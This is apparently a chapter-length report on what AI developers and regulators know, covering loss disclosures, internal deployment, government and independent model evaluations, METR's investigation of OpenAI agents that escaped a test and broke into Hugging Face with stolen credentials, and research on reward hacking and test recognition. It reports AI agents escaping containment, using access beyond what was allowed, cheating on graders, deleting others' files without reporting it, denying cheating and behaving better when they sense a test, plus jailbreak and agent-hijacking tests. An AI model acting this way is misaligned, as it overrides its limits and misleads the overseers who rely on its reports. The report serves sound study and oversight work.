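OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For most of those seven months, hardly anyone outside the company and its partners could have known what the model could do. OpenAI left the model's size, its training data and the computing power used out of the accompanying technical report, citing competition and safety. A developer also knows what it spent and which tests went badly. Before the release that led to the flattery episode, some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The public knows this only because OpenAI later chose to publish it.

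OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, covers how much the company's staff use AI agents, how that use compares with the cost of human labour, how many lines of code they change, and what its researchers think of the results. Much of this information must have existed in company records before anyone compiled it, as did information about the condition of Norway's wells before the 2006 survey.

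The inside figures can differ greatly from what outsiders had assumed. Analysts often measure a model by the longest task it can complete 80% of the time, judged by how long the task would take a person. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that outside estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI reports for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Work inside a company is messier than a benchmark, so both kinds of figure may be accurate for the tasks they cover. But a regulator who wants to know how soon AI will take over AI research needs the inside figure. Developers' private information can be more reassuring than outside estimates, as it was in this case.

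Outside evaluators see some of these facts but can't always share them. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published a chart in autumn 2026 that included unreleased models, and dprkay noted that METR had permission to share almost none of the chart's underlying data.

### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, which it released in 2022. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and about 0.69 for 0.5. The model's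 loss on a whole text is the average of the losses on its tokens.

Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that OpenAI's newest model gave to the correct next token typically rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterward.

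Nobody outside OpenAI could have made this calculation earlier, because OpenAI had measured the loss on its own private code, using base models from before reinforcement learning that it generally doesn't release. It also had a reason to keep the numbers private. Pachocki writes that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that developers rarely share such data.

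Outsiders could tell from the record that something had changed at OpenAI, but not what. One possible cause is that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which would be alarming if it continued. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) draws on public information to suggest a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI was catching up after struggling to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. More data could help distinguish the two explanations. Raschka, for instance, would like to see loss plotted against the computing power used in training, which OpenAI did not publish.

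Even OpenAI cannot tell what a model can do from its loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Broader capability indices also don't show the sharp break seen in the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the industry, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

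Pachocki wants developers to use loss to set common limits, which none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but lists drawbacks of using loss, including that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica explains that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

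### The cryptographic weaknesses

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, so until then the ignorance had apparently been shared by almost everyone who relied on the systems. (An intelligence agency might have been an exception. The US National Security Agency, or NSA, knew of one important code-breaking method in the 1970s, long before academics published it.)

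On December 2, the US government announced that AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some systems in use. Officials said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The companies say this newer mathematics does not share the weaknesses they found.

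The public knew much less. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the flaws weaken them slightly or break them. Rumours spread, including fears that banks would become vulnerable within days. Some of the confusion came from separate research Anthropic had already published on theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum methods.

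Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most corporate information, since a full account could help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the companies' conduct. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, yet they are withholding the exact dates of discovery and their methods. A June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they previously expected. They may only be cautious, but the date suggests that they take the findings seriously.

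The episode is encouraging because two competitors told the government what they had found. But the flaws were in other people's mathematics, and reporting them did the companies little harm and demonstrated what their models could do. DuPont would have had to report that its own product was reaching workers' babies. An AI company that discovers a serious fault in a model it is about to sell is in a position more like DuPont's.

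### Models that only employees use

The models that found the weaknesses were unreleased, and a company can use such models internally for valuable work long before it sells them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal deployment. Staff may use versions that lack the usual safeguards and comply with any request, and may let them read private code, run programs on company servers or start training runs. Amodei has said that AI writes about 90% of Anthropic's code.

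When a product goes on sale, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. None of this happens with an internal model. Kwon and Casper examined the main frontier AI laws and bills of 2025 in the United States and the European Union, and identified three gaps in how they treat internal use:

- Some rules leave it unclear whether they apply. California and New York cover internal use, for example, but do not define key terms such as "extensively".
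- Companies assess a model at set times, while an internal system may change continuously. The EU's code of practice requires a new assessment after a material change, but the developer decides what is material.
- Regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist. Under a proposed federal law they could demand a model's code and weights, but they would have to know which company to ask.

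The last gap is circular, because a regulator needs the information to begin the investigation that would uncover it. Other industries avoid this by giving officials early access. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial plans before they test on people.

Kwon and Casper studied the wording of the rules, so their work can't show how often companies have used the gaps. Closing the gaps also wouldn't give regulators a full understanding of companies' internal AI systems. An internal system may call on other AI systems and modify the code they run on, and the combination may behave in ways that none of its parts would alone. The company knows the combination exists, but may be no better than the regulator at predicting what it will do next.

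### Who can answer a regulator's questions

A regulator of frontier AI wants to know which models exist, what they can do, how they would behave if people relied on them, and what harm would result. Developers know more than regulators about the models themselves, but this advantage shrinks as the questions turn to the models' effects.

| Question | What developers know | What governments know | What stands in the way |
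|---|---|---|---|
| What exists? | Nearly everything about their own models, data and spending | Public releases, and whatever developers tell them | Non-disclosure |
| What can it do? | A good deal, usually months earlier | Results of the tests they can run or obtain | Late access, and tests that miss abilities |
| What would it do? | How it behaved in tests and internal use | Much less of the same evidence | Nobody can reliably predict behaviour in new conditions |
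| What harm would follow? | Some ways people might misuse it | More about attackers, hospitals and power grids | The outcome depends on people and defences outside the company |

Testing is getting harder even for specialists. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Governments have begun to test models themselves by arrangement with developers, which narrows the gap between what governments and developers know, mainly about what models can do.

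The government may be better informed on the last question. A developer can find out that its model writes working malicious software, but an intelligence agency knows more about who would use it, and a power grid operator knows more about what it could damage. Similarly, specialists in infection knew things about *E. coli* that neither the molecular biologists working on recombinant DNA nor NIH had taken into account.

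### Would full disclosure be enough?

Those who see information asymmetry as the main problem can argue that regulators could fix that part now. Interpretability may take decades, but a company can hand over a list of its models in an afternoon. Once METR had 13 numbers, it found the acceleration in OpenAI's loss in two days. Disclosure would also help with whatever remained unknown, because governments can't direct research at a model they have never heard of, or judge a developer's claim not to know about a risk without seeing whether it has looked for it.

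Even so, a regulator that received every file might be unable to say how dangerous a model was. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, accepted that firms know far more than their overseers, but added that people inside the firms were still learning what their technology could do. Howell also found that the EU's AI Act used the word "risk" 767 times but mentioned uncertainty only in the legal sense. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still found no stable scientific consensus, and noted that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models.

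*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that with frontier AI, nobody can even list the events to which probabilities should apply. This is ignorance in Sunstein's sense. By contrast, regulators assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it. People also tend to assume that the worst that can happen is the worst that has happened, so a clean record reassures them too much.

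They suggest that one group should write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters should estimate how likely and costly each would be. The US Treasury already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

In the simplest version of their model, the expected loss per year is the yearly rate of each kind of event times its average cost, added up over all kinds. Suppose that AI incidents of a familiar kind happen once in ten years and cost $1 billion, for an expected loss of $0.1 billion a year. A scenario writer then thinks of a new kind that underwriters expect once in 100 years at a cost of $50 billion. Including it raises the expected loss to $0.6 billion a year, six times the estimate based on experience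 alone, and that total still counts events no one has imagined as zero.

The method makes assumptions visible, but underwriters have no claims history for events that have never happened, so their numbers may be little better than guesses. Developers and governments have for years named some of the possible harms, including help with biological weapons and attacks on computer networks, so the claim that nobody can list the harms is too sweeping. Both of these risks can be partly tested, and facts about them are worth collecting even if the full list of harms is unknown.

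### How shared ignorance becomes private

A third view is that both accounts are right at different times. Before a company trains a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. The company's staff then find out before anyone else because they are the first to use it. The cryptographic weaknesses followed this course. At first hardly anyone knew about them, then only two companies did, and then those companies told the government. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of scaling allows for the same development.

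On this view, much depends on how long developers keep what they learn to themselves, and a fixed delay matters more when progress is faster. At the rate METR found for 2022 to 2025, a government that learned of OpenAI's progress six months late was behind by 0.011 in loss. At the later rate it would be behind by 0.078, as much as OpenAI's models had improved in three and a half years at the earlier rate. Loss is an imperfect measure of ability, so the actual gap in ability could be larger or smaller. But a reporting schedule that seemed adequate in 2024 could leave a regulator much further behind in 2026, even if no company became more secretive.

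What companies learn first also depends on what they choose to study. They have strong commercial reasons to find out whether a model can write software, and weaker ones to find out whether it makes users more isolated or helps criminals. If a bad answer would delay a release, a company may be better off not investigating, as some chemical makers were. The view that developers come to know more than regulators therefore fits the evidence on models' abilities better than the evidence on harm. Both developers and governments may remain ignorant of harms unless someone has a reason to fund the research.

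## Shared evaluations and joint research on AI, 2023–2026

Since 2023, governments, non-profits and rival developers have paid for some of the missing research on AI risks, usually by testing models with the developers' permission. In a shared evaluation, a developer and a government or outside body share the design, access or results of a test. Both can learn from it because each knows things the other does not. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that American government testers had found a way to hijack the computer that ChatGPT Agent was using for a customer. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

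### How an evaluation runs

The developer and the tester first agree on when the tester will receive the model, what it may look at and who may publish the results. The non-profit METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the report before METR published it. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* describes this review as a departure from METR's usual practice.

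At a minimum, testers get the same product that anyone can buy. A developer may also give them a version without safeguards, or the model's reasoning traces, which are the text it generates before its answer. OpenAI gave METR the reasoning traces and some background information for GPT-5, which allowed METR to be more confident in its conclusions.

The tester then chooses a risk and designs tasks to test for it. To test whether a model could break into a company's network, specialists might build a small imitation network, hide a password on a server and tell the model to find it. They keep the tasks private so that developers do not train on them, even by accident.

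A model may fail a test because the tester did not try hard enough, so testers give it tools, better instructions and repeated attempts. A model that can solve a task 5% of the time will probably fail a single attempt, but has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Repeated attempts also matter when testing safeguards. The security startup Gray Swan held a public contest in November 2026 to get models to break their rules, and the most resistant of 24 models did so in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 of them against that model has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

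In 2025 Princeton researchers spent about $40,000 evaluating nine models over 21,730 runs, or less than $2 a run. Running an agent for hours costs far more, as does hiring human experts whose results can be compared with the model's. Developers sometimes donate the computing, which helps small evaluators but also lets the developers influence how thoroughly their models are tested.

Scoring models is hard because they can cheat. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of research-engineering tasks, for instance by finding the answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returning it. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have overrated the model. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the American government's testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology,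 has warned that cheating "may become a larger threat to evaluation integrity" as models improve.

Finally, the tester writes a report, and the developer usually sees it first. A public version may leave out details that would help an attacker or embarrass the company, and readers can't easily tell which.

### Governments begin to test models

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do this and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute had no legal power to demand access to models. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had yet to give it early access.

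The United States announced its own institute at the same time as Britain, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models before and after release. That autumn the two governments jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Americans gave it 40 public hacking challenges, with up to ten attempts at each. It solved 32.5%, compared with 35% for the best older model in the comparison. The British used both public and private challenges, and it solved 36% of those at apprentice level, compared with 29% for the best older model.

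The American figures therefore suggested a slight decline, while the other government's suggested an improvement. The American difference means very little because it amounts to a single challenge, 13 solved instead of 14. But a government with only one of these tests might have drawn a conclusion from it.

In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of such institutes, which began by testing Meta's Llama 3.1 together. Small differences in how the institutes set up the same test changed the results. In a second exercise, they tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English and that automated graders sometimes disagreed with human ones. Both exercises used models that anyone could download, so the institutes did not need permission, but they also did not test the most capable models. A third exercise, in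 2025, covered agents. Like the countries that tested nanomaterials for the OECD, the institutes had to work out how to test while they were testing. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement".

The British institute had tested more than 30 models by then. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later. Developers had apparently learned something from attacks on their models, although seven hours is not long for a determined group.

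### Access in late 2026

American testing is still voluntary. The centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and later took its present name, CAISSI. It describes itself as industry's primary point of contact in the federal government and makes voluntary agreements with companies. A Trump administration order asks developers to give the government previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

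On August 3, 2026, the White House said it had finalised a framework for these tests. The framework covers models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. But Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, found that the government had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use, or when companies would start. The government had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

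Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. That reason does not explain why the public cannot know which companies take part or what happens after a bad result.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC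 News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It still issues guidance, and NIST has announced that a draft on how to measure the help AI gives people with dangerous tasks is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

The more immediate worry here is that politicians will win over the regulator, whereas economists who write about capture mostly worry that firms will. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead may not welcome a finding that one of their models is dangerous, and a centre that doesn't publish can't show that it resisted any pressure. Moving the officials could also have an innocent explanation, because the White House can coordinate agencies that a small office in the Commerce Department can't.

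The British institute also relies on agreements, but it has continued to publish awkward findings. In July 2026 it reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A few weeks later, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) described a British evaluation in which agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online. Such testing can itself do harm if the agents get out of the test, a problem that NIH's sealed laboratories were meant to prevent for recombinant DNA.

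### Two rivals exchange tests

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August.

On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but gave more wrong answers. Either company could have made its own models look better by reporting only refusals or only errors. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in many simulated situations, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Nearly all the models from both companies sometimes flattered users or went along with their delusions.

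Each company published some results that favoured its competitor, which makes the exercise more believable than most self-assessments. Each also brought tests that the other had not thought of. But the models were already on sale, so the findings could not affect the decision to release them. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had replaced most of its tested models in ChatGPT with GPT-5.

The exchange also depended on goodwill between competitors. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had broken its commercial terms, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

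### METR's investigation and three dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find information they needed for a task. Although OpenAI held the records, it took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

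OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and METR published their findings on August 26. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the exceptions they noted. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR also said it took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

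This access was unusually deep. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. But OpenAI decided whether to invite METR and what to redact. The investigators could report that a redaction was important, but they could not reverse it. Six days is also a short time to reconstruct what many agents did over most of a week.

On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI did not say what information was involved.

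The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident, and was given no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

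EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing necessary work. Outsiders can't judge whether the rule was reasonable, or whether the three researchers broke it, without knowing what they shared.

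Whoever is right, employees who have seen colleagues dismissed may tell evaluators less. METR needs employees to explain the records and mention what is missing from them. OpenAI could reduce the problem by agreeing with evaluators in writing on what staff may discuss, and by naming someone outside the company to settle disputes about it.

People also move between evaluators and developers. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak worked at the British institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception. Such moves spread scarce expertise, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, as Tirole and Laffont's model of capture would predict.

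| Evaluator | Most recent access | Basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | Previews of powerful models before release | Voluntary | The government has not published the terms |
| UK AI Security Institute | Several developers' models, some before release | Voluntary | It cannot demand a model |
| METR | Some unreleased models, and six days inside OpenAI | Invitation or contract | Developers control much of what it sees and may publish |
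| Rival developers (2025) | Each other's public models, with fewer safeguards | Voluntary exchange | Either side can stop |

### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

Most evaluations measure what a model can do by itself. A government worried about biological weapons also needs to know how much a model would help someone with little training, which a written exam for the model cannot show. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this with a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

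The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Seventy-seven could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, everyone worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. As in the polyoma experiments, the researchers used materials unlikely to hurt anyone, including a harmless virus and *E. coli* K-12. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

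The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. But the AI group did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference.

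After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, nine or ten people in the AI group would have finished instead of five. A trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that large.

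Several findings suggest why the models did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily spot the mistakes. Over time, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped.

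The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, funded the study along with two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel each had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication. Employees of six AI companies helped with the design and operations. Some of the models' safety filters were switched off, which outsiders could not ordinarily have arranged.

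Developers stood to benefit if the study found that their models gave little help. Hong and colleagues limited the influence of that interest by registering their plan in advance, keeping the assessors blind and publishing their code. The funders had no authority over the design, but they still had more of a role than funders of the Health Effects Institute, which keeps them out of decisions about what to publish.

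The results may not hold for the models of December 2026. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Newer biology systems make fewer errors in sequences, which were one of the main difficulties in the trial. People have become better at using AI and can connect models to tools that do more of the work. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used as an estimate of the worst case.

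Repeating the trial would be expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, about 22,600 paid hours in total, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Results from a trial this large will nearly always describe models that developers have since replaced. Governments could learn more by running smaller trials often and using an occasional large one to check whether quicker tests predict what people can do.

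### How often agents cheat

Quicker tests can keep up with new models. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company writes and runs. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job. The company keeps the test items private.

Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

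| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The small differences near the top mean little because the score is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between 4% and 60% is much too large to explain this way. It shows that developers can build agents that rarely cheat on tasks like these, and that some have sold models that cheat most of the time.

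These figures are hard to compare with the British institute's finding that all five models it tested cheated, though they look far better. The institute used hacking tasks and checked whether each model ever cheated, while Gray Swan used ordinary work and measured how often models cheated. The models also changed between July and December.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that a model that cheats when little is at stake may also do so in more serious settings. Anthropic researchers found some support for this in August 2026, when models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in worse ways. But a model that behaves well in 25 everyday scenarios might still cheat when the task is harder or the reward for cheating is greater, as the OpenAI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

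### Models that recognise a test

A low score could also mean that the model detected that it was being tested. In May 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can distort the result. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that they had trained o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as hiding information from a user, and that the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to remark in its reasoning that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it did so. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests. The researchers could see this only because they could read the model's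 reasoning. In a paper led by Korbak and Balesni that July, researchers from several developers and institutes had urged companies to preserve this ability.

OpenAI no longer relies on fixed tests alone. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes monitoring models during training and internal use, simulating real deployment, and having auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. It also discusses where each method falls short. Outsiders can run some fixed tests themselves, but they need the company's help to examine its training runs or internal use.

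### Joint research on what training teaches

The two sides have begun to fund research together as well as tests. In July 2025 the British institute opened a £15 million fund for research on alignment, or making models behave as people intend, with contributions from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and others. Researchers from several organisations have also written papers together, some of them on why models come to behave well when they are being tested.

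In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for reward-seeking in AI models. During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's answers. The model might learn to do what its users want, or it might become reward-seeking and do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. Both motives usually lead to the same answer, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

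To distinguish a model's wish to please graders from a wish to please users or developers, the researchers changed what the model believed by training it on invented documents that presented a false claim as fact. If the documents say only that graders prefer one way of writing a piece of code, a model that starts to write code that way may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like it too. The documents therefore also say that users or developers want the opposite, so the model has to follow one preference or the other.

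Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Reinforcement learning in that run therefore seems to have made the model give more weight to its grader.

The method also helps with models that recognise tests. The model learns the belief in training, so the test question can look like an ordinary request, with no sign of a grader. But training on invented documents might change the model in other ways, and the results come from one run of one model. Outsiders could not have done the study without access to OpenAI's unreleased versions of o3.

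On December 3, 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical account of how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that if a developer uses a fixed amount of computing on more varied tasks, training will favour strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking reward.

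A simplified example shows why. Suppose that each round of training doubles the strength of every strategy that works on that round's task, and that a habit suited to one task starts out 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking. After 20 rounds on the same task, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 1,000 times as strong. If the developer instead uses 20 different tasks, each with its own habit, each habit doubles only once. Reward-seeking works on every task, so it doubles 20 times and ends up about 500 times as strong as any habit.

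*Physics of RL*, an essay with a similar toy model, finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it is very rare at first, provided training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the training must be. Both models leave out a great deal, including any penalty for reward-seeking that a developer might add.

If the prediction is right, it is bad news for the companies whose employees helped make it, because varied training is also how they make models useful for many kinds of work. Academics can test the prediction on small models. Testing it on a frontier model would require repeating an expensive training run with more varied and less varied tasks, and only the developers have the models and computing power for that.

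## Assurance cases for AI, 2024–2026

A test can measure how many hacking challenges an AI model solves, but someone still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. In 2024, researchers began to propose that AI developers set out the reasoning behind such decisions in assurance cases, like those British law requires from offshore oil operators. The format could suit a technology that nobody fully understands, because developers have to state their assumptions, but it could also make guesses look more rigorous than they are.

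### From oil platforms to language models

In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make that its model is safe: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or credible AI advisers consider it safe. They expected the first argument to weaken as models improved. That October, Marie Buhl and colleagues explained how a developer would put together a safety case and how companies and governments could use it.

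The next month, Britain's AI Security Institute helped write a detailed template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. In 2025 its researchers worked on an example case for safeguards against misuse, and on a sketch of how a developer might argue that a model trained through debates is honest. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral training centre, applies methods from older safety-critical industries to a case about models that deceive their developers and could help with weapons.

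Most of these documents concerned hypothetical models. In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on a real one, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. It did not think these general claims were enough, so it also examined the most likely routes to harm one at a time. METR read drafts with and without redactions and published *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic now publishes such documents regularly and calls them risk reports, much as Haddon-Cave, after the Nimrod crash, wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases".

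### Building a case and defeating it

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model can't give a novice serious help in breaking into a company's network. Security specialists first list threat scenarios, the ways a novice might use the model, such as to find an unknown flaw in the company's software or to trick an employee into revealing a password. They need to include every kind of attack in which the model could make a serious difference, but not every possible attack.

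The developer then turns the scenarios into 50 test tasks. It argues that a model that fails the tasks couldn't give serious help with the real attacks either, which holds only if the tasks are no harder than the attacks. A written exam can support this claim only while models fail it, although passing does not prove that a model is dangerous.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology exam on which human experts scored 22%, and Anthropic reports the result only to show the trend. The research group Epoch AI counted the biological evaluations in developers' model cards and found that automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

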